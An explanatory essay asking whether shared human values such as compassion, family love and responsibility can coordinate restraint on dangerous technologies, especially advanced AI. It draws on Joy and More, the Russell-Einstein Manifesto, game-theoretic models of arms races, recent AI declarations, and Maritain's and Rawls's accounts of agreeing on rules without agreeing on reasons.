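# Can shared human values coordinate global action on dangerous technologies?

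## The question and the ideas needed to judge it

A dangerous technology is one whose misuse or failure could kill very many people or harm all countries. The usual examples are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A state or company that holds back from such a technology gains little safety if its rivals continue, so restraint generally requires coordination, in which each party acts expecting the others to do their part. Advocates of restraint have often appealed to moral commitments they believe all humans share, such as love of family, compassion and a sense of responsibility. Sceptics doubt that such commitments can bind rival powers. Two essays from the spring of 2000, one by a computer scientist and one by a philosopher, state both views sharply.

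### Joy and More

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, asked the world to give up some lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for the magazine *Wired*, he argued that these fields differ from nuclear physics because their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Knowledge alone would also be enough to make them, without rare materials or large plants, so a small group could do what had once taken a government. He considered leaving the Earth, which would abandon most people, and building technological shields, which he judged would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. That left "relinquishment", which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

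Joy wrote that the future would be much less dangerous "if we could agree, as a species, what we wanted". Without such agreement he expected an arms race, which would be very hard to end once it began. He looked for an ethical basis in *Ethics for the New Millennium*, in which the Dalai Lama asks people to live with compassion and to restrain themselves out of a sense of responsibility. Joy also cited the ban on biological weapons as a model and called for inspections on an unprecedented scale. He wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they suffered for it. He admitted that inspection would be harder than in 1945, because commercial and military work are hard to separate in the new fields. But he said little about how a more compassionate public would bring a rival's laboratories under inspection.

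The philosopher Max More replied in May for the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits. His *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) argues that relinquishment could not work, because the world's six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies that offered both huge benefits and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. He also argued that partial restraint would be worse than none, since it would disarm responsible people and leave the most powerful tools to the hateful and the authoritarian. He preferred to speed up research in open societies and work on defences, with voluntary limits on particular dangerous designs.

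More also argued that giving up the research would itself be wrong. Billions of people suffered from illness and hunger that the new technologies might relieve, and he described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" already under way. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he added, it would not necessarily be the most ethical choice, because mere survival was not enough. (Some of his intellectual heirs would welcome AI as humanity's successor.) More suspected that he and Joy disagreed about basic values as well as facts. He thought Joy put safety, stability and caution above all, while he himself put the relief of suffering and the drive to go beyond existing limits first.

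More's claim about the six billion is a forecast, so evidence about how people and states cooperate can support or weaken it. The moral charge is harder to settle with such evidence, because it would still apply even if every laboratory in the world complied.

### An earlier appeal

Joy regretted that the Pugwash Conferences, a series of scientists' meetings on arms control, started about fifteen years too late. The conferences grew out of an earlier appeal to common humanity. In December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk on nuclear war, "Man's Peril". McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* recounts that Russell thought an authoritative statement by scientists on what such a war would do would be a modest first step. The statement came out on 9 July 1955, signed by Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others. Pugwash's *London launch of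 the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* says that it led directly to the first conference in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957.

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) is best known for the plea "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest". Its signatories spoke as members of a species and asked readers to set aside their feelings about communism while considering whether it would survive. They also saw a difficulty with this appeal. The word "mankind", they wrote, feels vague and abstract, and people scarcely imagine that they, their children and their grandchildren are in danger.

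They also did not expect humane feeling to hold a treaty together under pressure. They predicted that both sides would start making hydrogen bombs as soon as war broke out, whatever they had agreed in peacetime, because if only one side made them, that side would win. They still welcomed an agreement to renounce the bombs as a first step, because each side would fear a surprise attack less if it believed the other had sincerely carried out the agreement. Their closing resolution asked governments to acknowledge that a world war could not further their own purposes, which appeals to self-interest more than to compassion.

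### What it means to share a value

Joy and the signatories of 1955 both appealed to a humanist ethic, a morality that rests on the worth and welfare of human beings as such and claims to hold across nations and religions. Such an ethic can be religious or secular. The Dalai Lama (2017), though a monk, argues for a secular version in *New Ethic for a Small Planet*. He reasons that an ethics based on any one religion would appeal only to some people, so the world needs one that believers and non-believers can equally accept. He thinks this is possible because human beings are by nature inclined towards love and compassion.

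When people claim that humanity shares such values, they may mean any of three things.

A value is shared in form when everyone holds it but each person directs it at someone or something different. Nearly all parents care most for their own child. Two parents who agree about this may still compete for the last place at a good school because each wants it for their own child.

A value is shared in aim when it gives everyone the same goal. Neighbours who draw water from the same well all want it to be clean. Each may still leave the cleaning to the others, but none of them benefits from the water being dirty.

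A value ranking is the order of priority a person or society gives its values when they conflict. Two sisters share a ranking if both put their mother's safety ahead of her independence. If one puts independence first, they will disagree about moving her to a nursing home, even though both want her to be safe and independent.

Much of the rhetoric about dangerous technology shifts between these meanings. The Manifesto's reference to children and grandchildren invokes a value shared in form, since each reader thinks of their own. It leads to a common aim only if the danger threatens everyone's children together and no parent believes that a bigger arsenal would protect theirs. In *The Global Community*, the Dalai Lama makes a more demanding call for "universal responsibility", writing that people must learn to work for the benefit of all mankind and not just for self, family or nation. That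 would be a value shared in aim, but he presents it as something people still have to learn. He says they already share the desire to be happy and not to suffer, which is a value shared in form.

More and Joy both cared about survival and the relief of disease, but they disagreed largely about how to rank such values. Some philosophers doubt that a complete ranking is possible. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that values such as justice, friendship and achievement are plural and often cannot be measured on one scale, so several choices may be reasonable and none of them best. If that is right, two people who accept the same humanist ethic can disagree about which research to stop without either being mistaken.

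### Two games

Agreeing on values is different from jointly restraining a technology. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to separate the two. Suppose that two states can each restrain a technology or race to build it. Each gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race. These numbers represent how much a state prefers each outcome, and they may reflect moral concerns as well as wealth or power. The two games compared here share these numbers and differ only in what a state gets by racing while the other restrains.

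| A state's own payoff | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 3 | 0 |
| It races, in the prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| It races, in the assurance game | 2 | 1 |

With a payoff of 4 for the lone racer, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the chance that the other state restrains. Restraint is then worth 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1. Racing is worth 1 more whatever *p* is. Trust does not help, because even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both restrained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that this result does not depend on selfishness, because members of a group who each rationally pursue their goals, whatever those goals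 are, may all achieve less than if they had not.

If the payoff of 4 falls to 2, restraint is still worth 3*p*, but racing is worth only 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = *p* + 1. Restraint is the better choice when 3*p* > *p* + 1, that is, when *p* is greater than one half. If a state puts the chance of the other's restraint at 60 per cent, it expects 1.8 from restraint and 1.6 from racing, so it restrains itself. At 40 per cent it expects 1.2 from restraint and 1.4 from racing, so it races. This is an assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone.

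The threshold of one half depends on these numbers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the stag hunt, each hunter gets 4 from a shared stag, 3 from a hare whatever the other does, and nothing from hunting the stag alone. A hunter therefore does better on average by cooperating only if more than three-quarters confident that the other will too.

A shared ethic could change these payoffs. Suppose that each state in the prisoner's dilemma adds *w* times the other's payoff to its own. If the other state restrains, restraint is worth 3 + 3*w* and racing is worth 4. If the other state races, restraint is worth 4*w* and racing is worth 1 + *w*. Restraint is the better choice in both cases if *w* exceeds one third, so a state need not care about the other as much as it cares about itself. A shared ethic could also change what states expect of each other. If it is widely known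 to be sincere, it raises *p*, but that helps only in the assurance game.

Fear can change the payoffs too, and researchers disagree about how far it has done so in the AI race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries competing to build AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country tends to accelerate when the perceived gains from being first exceed the perceived risks, and cooperation becomes more stable when the risks seem greater. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is already an assurance game because it threatens war, loss of control over the AI and the collapse of democratic checks at home. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual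 racing and 0 for restraining alone. With these payoffs, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the other side restrains is above one in nine.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for how bad loss of control must look, under a given set of assumptions, before the game between rival states changes. Suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race that they are fairly sure someone can win, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner has raced. Racing is the only stable outcome as long as the states put the cost of catastrophe below about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game. Above that, pausing is the better choice even against a rival that races. The exact figures deserve little weight because the model treats each state as a single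 mind making a single choice, but they show how the same two rivals can face different games depending on how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman argue that states need not adopt this humanist standpoint, because their own survival gives each of them enough reason to hold back. If they are right, the remaining work is mostly to assure each state that the others will hold back too. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that the difficulty is verification, which means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it.

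### Four positions

Joy's hope fits the view that humanity already shares an ethic strong enough to guide action on dangerous technologies. Other writers think people can support the same principles for different moral or religious reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. A more sceptical school holds that states restrain themselves when interest and enforcement make restraint worthwhile, whatever their citizens believe about compassion. More's reply suggests that talk of common human values hides disagreement about what to protect and what to sacrifice for it.

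Several of the questions that divide these positions are empirical. Do people everywhere hold the same values, and do they rank them alike? Do they cooperate with strangers abroad, or mainly with members of their own group or nation, which researchers call parochial cooperation? With earlier weapons, did moral appeals restrain anyone, and did they create a taboo, a norm that makes an act unthinkable whatever its advantages? With AI, do governments that endorse the same principles mean the same thing by them, and what has moved governments to agree so far? Another question is philosophical and can't be answered by surveying people: whether people who share a morality, and all follow it faithfully, can still defeat each other's aims.

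## The case that humanity shares an ethic strong enough to guide action

### The Global Ethic of 1993

In September 1993 the Parliament of the World's Religions, an interfaith gathering, met in Chicago and tried to write down the morality its members already shared. The Catholic theologian Hans Küng (1993) drafted the text with help from nearly 200 scholars, and 143 religious leaders signed it, including Buddhists, Christians, Hindus, Jews and Muslims. *Global Ethic Standards* (Weltethos) lists the Dalai Lama first among the signatories. In the declaration, *Towards a Global Ethic* (Parliament of the World's Religions, 1993), they affirmed that the religions already teach a common set of core values. They wrote that people know this truth, but that it is "yet to be lived in heart and action". On this view, the remaining work is to get people, companies and states to act on values they already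 hold.

The signatories put the golden rule at the centre: what you do not wish done to yourself, do not do to others. They called it unconditional and applied it to races, nations and religions as well as to families. They paired it with the demand that everyone treat every human being humanely. According to the Berkley Center's *The Global Ethic*, Küng wanted these principles to have a religious foundation but no theological language, so that they would exclude nobody.

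Küng drew four commitments from these two principles, which The Interfaith Observer lists as non-violence and respect for life; solidarity and a just economic order; tolerance and truthfulness; and equal rights and partnership between men and women. Each restates an old commandment. For example, "You shall not kill" becomes respect for life, and "You shall not lie" becomes a duty to speak and act truthfully. In 2018, the Parliament added a fifth commitment, to sustainability and care for the Earth.

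Some of this bears directly on dangerous technologies. Under respect for life, the signatories called armament "a mistaken path" and disarmament "the commandment of the times". Under economic justice, they asked powerful people to seek a fair compromise between competing interests and not to assume that ruthless competition is inevitable. A state that took this seriously would at least have to ask whether its race with a rival was unavoidable.

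The declaration also contains an answer to the worry that love of family is shared only in form, since each parent cares most for their own child. "We consider humankind our family," the signatories wrote, and they listed nationalism among the kinds of selfishness that people should reject. They held that nations and religions can practise only what people have first experienced in their personal and family relationships. On this account, people learn a kind of care through family love that they can later extend to strangers. The signatories gave no evidence for this psychological claim.

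They were more careful in explaining why governments need an ethic. They argued that laws and conventions alone cannot create or enforce a better global order, because justice and peace depend on whether people are ready to act justly, and that rights without morality "cannot long endure". The argument has some force for any treaty on a dangerous technology. Inspectors cannot watch every laboratory all the time, so a treaty works better if the people working there think breaking it would be wrong.

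*Toward a Global Ethic* (Hinduism Today, 1993) reported that the leaders assembled at the Parliament did not accept Küng's draft "as is". They thought it needed more work to reflect divergent views and wanted to help create the ethic, not merely sign it, so they treated the text as a starting point for further dialogue. The signatories had also chosen to attend an interfaith meeting, which makes them more likely than most believers to look for common ground. Their signatures are good evidence that leaders of very different faiths can endorse the same principles, but weaker evidence that their followers would put those principles ahead of national loyalty.

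### Jonas and the need for a new ethic

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that rules such as the golden rule were no longer enough to govern modern technology. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973) begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises human cleverness. The chorus describes people ploughing the Earth and netting the sea without exhausting either. As long as that seemed true, Jonas argued, nature needed no human care, and morality only had to govern how people in the city treated one another.

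He found the same limits in the best-known moral rules. "Love thy neighbor as thyself", the golden rule and Immanuel Kant's command never to treat a person merely as a means all concern people who are alive at the same time and deal with each other. A person of good will needed no special knowledge to follow these rules, because the effects of an act appeared soon and close by. Nobody blamed people for the unintended later effects of a well-meant, well-planned act.

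Jonas thought that technology had changed this. Its effects now spread across the planet and far into the future, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so each generation acts in a situation that earlier actions have altered and for which past experience is a poor guide. This makes knowledge a moral duty. But the ability to predict effects lags behind the ability to cause them, so people also have a duty to recognise how little they know. In his view, the old rules of justice, charity and honesty still hold between neighbours, but they do not cover what large numbers of people now do together, and no earlier ethics had to consider whether humanity would continue to exist.

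In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Jonas reworked Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Jonas's rule, in the translation quoted in transnational.live's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023), is to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". It judges an action by its effects on the future rather than by the principle behind it, which suits a technology that well-meaning people might develop with terrible results.

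Jonas also held that predictions of harm should outweigh predictions of benefit, as when some experts expect a technology to cure diseases and others expect it to end humanity. His reason was that nobody is entitled to gamble with humanity's existence. Max More would object that survival alone is not enough. Jonas might partly agree, since his rule protects "genuine" human life, which people could lose without dying out. They would disagree about what counts as genuine, because More hoped to change human nature and Jonas considered such changes dangerous.

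Jonas based this duty on the claim that nature tends towards conscious life, and that this tendency makes the existence of such life good in itself. He conceded that the dominant scientific view of nature excludes such purposes. People can accept his rule without accepting this claim, but they then need another reason for the rule.

Jonas said that humanity needs a new ethic, while Küng said that it already has one. Their views are easier to reconcile if the motive is old and only its object is new. Jonas modelled all responsibility on a parent's care for a newborn, who can offer nothing in return and whose need is enough to create the duty. Future generations are in the same position. If nearly everyone already understands this duty from family life, the change that technology requires is to recognise how many more people it now covers. The Parliament's 1993 declaration also mentioned a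 special responsibility towards future generations, and the commitment added in 2018 extends concern to "today's and tomorrow's children".

### What recent appeals about AI ask for

Four appeals from 2025 and 2026 apply this kind of thinking to AI. They come from a pope, a federation of non-believers, an American political coalition and a meeting of Nobel laureates.

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter on Catholic teaching. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that Leo called for a global effort to protect human dignity and promote a just peace by shaping and regulating AI. He urged governments, AI builders and civil society not to leave the pivotal decisions to a technological elite. Catholics traditionally base human dignity on the belief that God made people in his own image.

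Non-believers had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. The *Luxembourg Declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (Humanists International, 2025) rests on "reason, evidence, and our shared humanity". The humanists want humans to keep control of decisions that deeply affect people's lives. They ask governments and business leaders to commit to long-term AI safety research and to reduce long-term risks to human survival. They do not ask anyone to stop or slow AI development, and they want people to be ambitious in using AI to increase human freedom.

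In the United States, a coalition of religious, conservative and progressive groups made stronger demands. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) is based on the conviction that AI should serve humanity, not the reverse. Its supporters want governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. They also want off-switches on powerful systems and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes how the coalition wrote its 33 principles in a series of workshops and ratified them in New Orleans. The endorsers include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

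The laureates met near Rome in July 2026. More than 200 people signed their declaration, according to Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration* (2026). *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), usually known as the Rome Declaration, calls for a "coordinated slowdown" of the most advanced AI, supported by verification. It says that no organisation should start a fully automated process in which AI improves itself unless people can monitor and halt it. It also proposes a treaty against the reckless use of AI in the command of nuclear weapons. It bases these proposals on a shared responsibility to present and future generations, and closes with the Russell-Einstein Manifesto's plea to remember our humanity.

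The wording of the declarations differs most on family and compassion:

| Declaration | Family | Compassion | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament of the World's Religions (1993) | Humankind as one family, with duties between spouses and between parents and children | For all who suffer | Each person's, for every action and omission |
| Humanists International (2025) | No mention | One of five guiding values | To one another, future generations, other animals and the wider ecosystem |
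| Future of Life Institute (2026) | A bond that AI should not supplant | No mention | Mainly the legal liability of companies and executives |
| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly (2026) | No mention | No mention | Shared, to present and future generations, with liability for developers |

Only the 1993 declaration contains all three commitments that people most often describe as universal. Responsibility is the only one that appears in every text, and its meaning changes from a moral attitude in 1993 to something closer to a legal rule in the American declaration. Leaving out compassion is not the same as rejecting it, since a group writing about liability law may have no occasion to mention it. Even so, when people with different outlooks try to agree on what to do about AI, they write more about responsibility than about love.

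The two texts that mention family also use it differently. The religious leaders used it as an image for caring about everyone. The American coalition wants to protect actual families, along with friendships and faith communities, from AI companions that might replace them. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, one of the coalition's backers, said that AI should work for the good of the family, the American worker and the common good. A Chinese parent could easily share the first and last of these aims, but the good of the American worker is a national aim, which could be as much a reason to win an AI race as to call it off.

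The recent texts agree more closely about power and control. Leo, the humanists, the American coalition and the laureates all object to a small group deciding the future of AI. All three AI declarations would also reserve certain decisions for humans, but they differ on which ones. The laureates mention nuclear launches and self-improving systems, while the humanists include any decision that deeply affects people's lives. Several of the strongest demands come from only one group each. Only the coalition asks for a ban on superintelligence and rejects legal personhood for AI, and only the laureates call for governments and companies to coordinate a slowdown. Among the recent groups, only the humanists include other animals in their statement of responsibility.

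Supporters can point to some evidence that ordinary people share these concerns. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters in the United States chose between opposing statements about AI. Eighty per cent preferred a future in which AI serves people under firm human control, and 10 per cent preferred fast development with light rules. Eighty-nine per cent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 73 per cent of Donald Trump's chose the first view. Sixty-nine per cent of all respondents agreed with the conditional ban on superintelligence, and 9 per cent disagreed.

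These are large majorities in a divided country, but the poll offered an easier choice than governments face. Its statements contrasted human control with speed and light regulation, and voters who prefer control to speed may think differently if control means letting another country get ahead. The institute that wrote the statements also supports the declaration. Everyone in the sample was American, so the poll is evidence of agreement across parties but not across countries.

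### How an ethic could coordinate rivals

A shared ethic can restrain a technology only if it changes what rival states or companies do. It could do this by changing what they want or what they expect of one another.

Compassion and the golden rule would work by changing what states want. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a state that defects alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state would cooperate if it gave the other's payoff more than one third of the weight it gave its own. The golden rule, taken literally, requires equal weight, so states could fall well short of it and still cooperate.

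Both states have to care, however. Suppose one state gives its rival's payoff half the weight of its own, while the rival gives none to anyone else's. If the rival races, the caring state values restraint at 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 and racing at 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5, so it restrains. The rival then collects 4 and the caring state gets nothing. This is the outcome More predicted when he warned that partial restraint would disarm the responsible. An ethic of compassion therefore needs to reach every party that could build the technology, or at least every party that matters.

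Responsibility for the human future, by contrast, gives both states the same thing to care about. Suppose neither cares about the other, but each subtracts 2 from its payoff if either races, because a race endangers future generations whoever starts it. Mutual restraint still gives each state 3. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2, and for racing together from 1 to −1. A state that holds back while its rival races gets −2.

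Let *p* again be the chance that the other state restrains. Restraint is now worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2 on average, and racing is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1, so restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. The shared concern turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Fear for one's own country can have the same effect, but a concern like Jonas's would also move leaders who expected the harm to arrive long after their deaths. Such a concern would not make restraint the better choice against a rival certain to race, because in this example the damage happens whether or not the first state restrains.

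In an assurance game, a shared ethic only has to convince each side that the other is likely enough to hold back, even if it makes no one kinder. A joint public declaration can help because all the signatories can see what the others have endorsed and know that the others can see it too. The religious leaders of 1993 hoped that faith could provide "a fundamental sense of trust". The laureates in Rome argued that without facts there is no truth, without truth no trust, and without trust no dialogue, verification or restraint.

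But a state that secretly plans to race also gains from convincing its rival to restrain. Its payoff rises from 1 to 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, and even in the assurance game that results from a shared concern for the future, it rises from −1 to 2. Such a state would willingly sign a declaration, so its signature alone reveals little about its plans.

People who believe in a shared ethic can reply that lying has consequences wherever others condemn it. The Parliament of the World's Religions held that its rule against lying applies to states, and that politicians who lie to their people deserve to lose their offices. If voters act on that belief, a government has a reason not to sign agreements it does not intend to keep. This reply works well for countries where journalists can expose a broken promise and voters can punish it. It is much weaker for a secret programme in a closed state,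 where trust would have to come mainly from verification.

It also matters who makes the promise. Clarke notes that the laureates' assembly included AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they could not commit their employers, let alone their governments. A rival state learns little from their signatures about what Washington or Beijing will do. Two weeks later, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted the means to slow down together, as one would expect from people who think they are in an assurance game and do not want to be the only ones to stop.

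### Are the declarations too vague?

Critics complain that texts like these are too general to guide anyone. The laureates oppose the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command but do not define "reckless". The American coalition would lift its ban on superintelligence after a "broad scientific consensus" but does not say who would decide whether one exists. Two governments could sign either text and still disagree about every actual system. The religious leaders of 1993 anticipated part of this problem when they admitted that universal agreement would be difficult on many disputed questions, including the ethics of science.

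Defenders answer that a declaration begins a norm, which lawyers and officials can make precise later. The Parliament of the World's Religions asked doctors, scientists, business people and politicians to write detailed codes for their own professions, and Joy's proposed oath for scientists would have been one such code. The Parliament's leaders also presented their work as moral support for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments adopted that document in 1948 without making it legally binding, and in 1966 they agreed on two treaties that turned most of its principles into legal duties.

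Some backers of the recent texts also expect principles to come first and rules later. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called the Rome Declaration "a useful starting point" whose practical value depends on whether governments turn its principles into rules. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the American declaration but noted that its liability provisions would need more detail before they could become policy. A few demands are already precise enough to write into law, such as the laureates' rule that no automated system should make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The coalition's requirement of an off-switch is nearly precise enough.

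This answer is fair about timing, since governments rarely draft a detailed rule before many people want one. But drafting can reopen disagreements that general language had hidden. The humanists want to reduce the risks to human survival and also to use AI ambitiously in science and medicine. A lawyer writing rules for a slowdown would have to decide how much medical progress to delay for how much safety, and an appeal to shared humanity does not settle that. Jonas's principle comes closer to settling it, because it gives the bad forecast more weight when humanity's existence is at stake. It is also much more controversial than the golden rule, and More would not have accepted it.

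## The case for agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

In 1946 the United Nations (UN) set up a Commission on Human Rights, chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, and asked it to draft an international bill of rights. Its eighteen members had to write something that Christians, Muslims, liberals and Marxists could all accept. In December 1948 the General Assembly adopted the result, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions.

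The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain told a story about a meeting on human rights in his introduction to a book of essays on the subject, which UNESCO published in 1949. Someone at the meeting was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they agreed about the rights, but "on condition that no one asks us why".

If Maritain was right, people can work together to restrain a dangerous technology without sharing an ethic. A Catholic may support a treaty that keeps machines from launching nuclear weapons because only a person can answer to God for a killing, and a general may support the same treaty because machines make mistakes.

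### What Maritain claimed and what UNESCO found

Maritain had explained his reasoning in a speech to UNESCO's second conference, which appears in the Jacques Maritain Center's *The Range of Reason*. He thought modern people no longer shared any foundation for theoretical thought. He did not want UNESCO to invent one, because a common doctrine would probably shrink to nothing in discussion. But UNESCO's goal was practical, so its members needed to agree only on principles of action. A Christian and a rationalist could both support a democratic charter while justifying it in incompatible ways. Maritain was sure his own justification was the true one and considered it essential to know who was right, but he denied that anyone could demand that others accept a justification along with the principles. He called agreement on principles of action "the last refuge of intellectual agreement among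 men", though enough to begin a great work.

His claim was narrower than the story suggests. He meant principles that "free peoples" already recognised, and the Christian and the rationalist he described both believed in democracy. He also said that fear of the atomic bomb was not enough to make people wise. He thought lasting peace required a law above sovereign states, but that such a law was impossible at the time.

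UNESCO had meanwhile surveyed thinkers on the philosophical basis of human rights, and its 1949 book gave later readers the impression that the survey had found a consensus. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, who searched archives in Paris, Chicago and Houston, reports in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018) that UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires in the spring of 1947 and received around sixty replies. A committee of experts sent its conclusions to Roosevelt's commission, most of whose members apparently didn't know the survey existed. The commission voted 8 to 4 not to pass the report to member states or use it in the drafting.

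The replies contained little consensus either. In *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale estimates that only 12 per cent of the essays clearly supported the form and structure of what became the declaration. All but one of these supporters were American. Communists, socialists and social democrats, who made up one of the largest groups, challenged the whole liberal idea of human rights. Three members of UNESCO's committee, including its chair, wrote deeply critical essays. Other respondents wanted a declaration of duties, and the anthropologist Melville Herskovits rejected the project on cultural grounds. Only one of the 57 submissions came from a woman. When scholars rediscovered the survey in the late 1990s, they used it as evidence that human rights are universal, a use Goodale disputes in *The Myth of Universality*.

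Some of this fits Maritain's view, since UNESCO had asked about foundations, where he expected disagreement. But many respondents also rejected the proposed rights or wanted a different kind of document, so they disagreed about the rules too. The 1948 vote is better evidence that governments with opposed ideologies can endorse the same list of rights, although much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and the declaration was not binding.

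### Rawls on consensus and truce

John Rawls asked for more agreement than the people in Maritain's story had reached. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) begins from the fact that citizens of a free society hold different religions and philosophies. He thought they always would, because only an oppressive state could make everyone accept a single doctrine. Citizens can still agree on principles of justice for their main institutions. One supports religious freedom because her faith requires it. Another derives it from a general philosophy of freedom, such as Kant's or Mill's. A third has no complete philosophy but thinks fair cooperation normally outweighs whatever conflicts with it. When they argue in public about what is just, all three can appeal to the principles they share.

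Rawls expected critics to call this a mere truce, and he illustrated a truce with a treaty between two states with opposed interests. Prudent negotiators choose terms that neither state would gain by breaking, and make sure that both know it. Each state then keeps the treaty out of national interest, including its interest in a good reputation. But each remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

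Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century were in a similar position. Both believed that rulers had a duty to suppress heresy, so toleration would have lasted only until one side became dominant. In an overlapping consensus, by contrast, each group supports the principles on moral grounds and would keep supporting them if it became dominant.

In the assurance game, interest is enough to sustain a treaty between states that trust each other, because mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state and racing alone is worth only 2. If a technical breakthrough raised the payoff for racing alone to 4, each state would gain by cheating. But if both states think cheating is wrong, and this lowers the value they place on it by more than 1, each still does better by restraining itself as long as the other does.

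Rawls was describing consensus within constitutional democracies that have a long common tradition. He left relations between states for later and did not claim that rival states could reach this kind of consensus. By his description, an arms treaty between enemies begins as a truce. He also listed the use of nuclear weapons among the questions that would remain controversial even within a democracy.

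Rawls thought that people could come to value a truce they had first accepted reluctantly, as the alternative to endless conflict. Most people's beliefs are loosely organised, so they can come to value toleration without asking whether it fits their religion. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise the religious belief and keep the arrangement. Rawls suggested that it is hard to believe in the damnation of people with whom one has long cooperated on fair terms. He also assumed that people will do their part in arrangements they consider fair if they have reasonable assurance that others will do theirs. These are the preferences of players in an assurance game, and in his account the players trust one another more with each year of successful cooperation.

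### Cases, norms and minimal demands

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) doubted that people who disagree about the good life will agree on abstract principles of justice. He was interested in how judges with different philosophies manage to decide many cases quickly. They often agree only on who should win and on a narrow reason for it, which Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement. Similarly, one person may support a law protecting an endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might one day provide a medicine.

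Rawls was more interested in people who agree on abstractions but disagree about particulars, which Sunstein knew also happens. For example, people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Legislators who cannot agree on how safe a product should be may tell a regulator to ensure "a margin of safety", which leaves officials who had no part in the agreement to decide how wide the margin should be.

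People can agree on particulars without first settling a complete ranking of values. Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer, a member of the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts, on why it relied on past practice instead of working out a rational system of its own. Breyer suggested that anyone who doubted the difficulty should rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve and ask some friends to do the same, and he predicted that the lists would not match.

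In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor applied Rawls's idea to whole civilisations. He hoped that each could reach the same norms of conduct from its own beliefs about God, nature and human life. Those norms need not take the legal form that Westerners give them. A right to life, for example, differs from a rule against killing because people can in principle waive a right and have a role in enforcing it. Critics such as Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, saw this legal culture as dangerously individualistic. Taylor thought that a society might adopt either the legal forms or the philosophy behind them without the other, though he suspected that both would need some changes.

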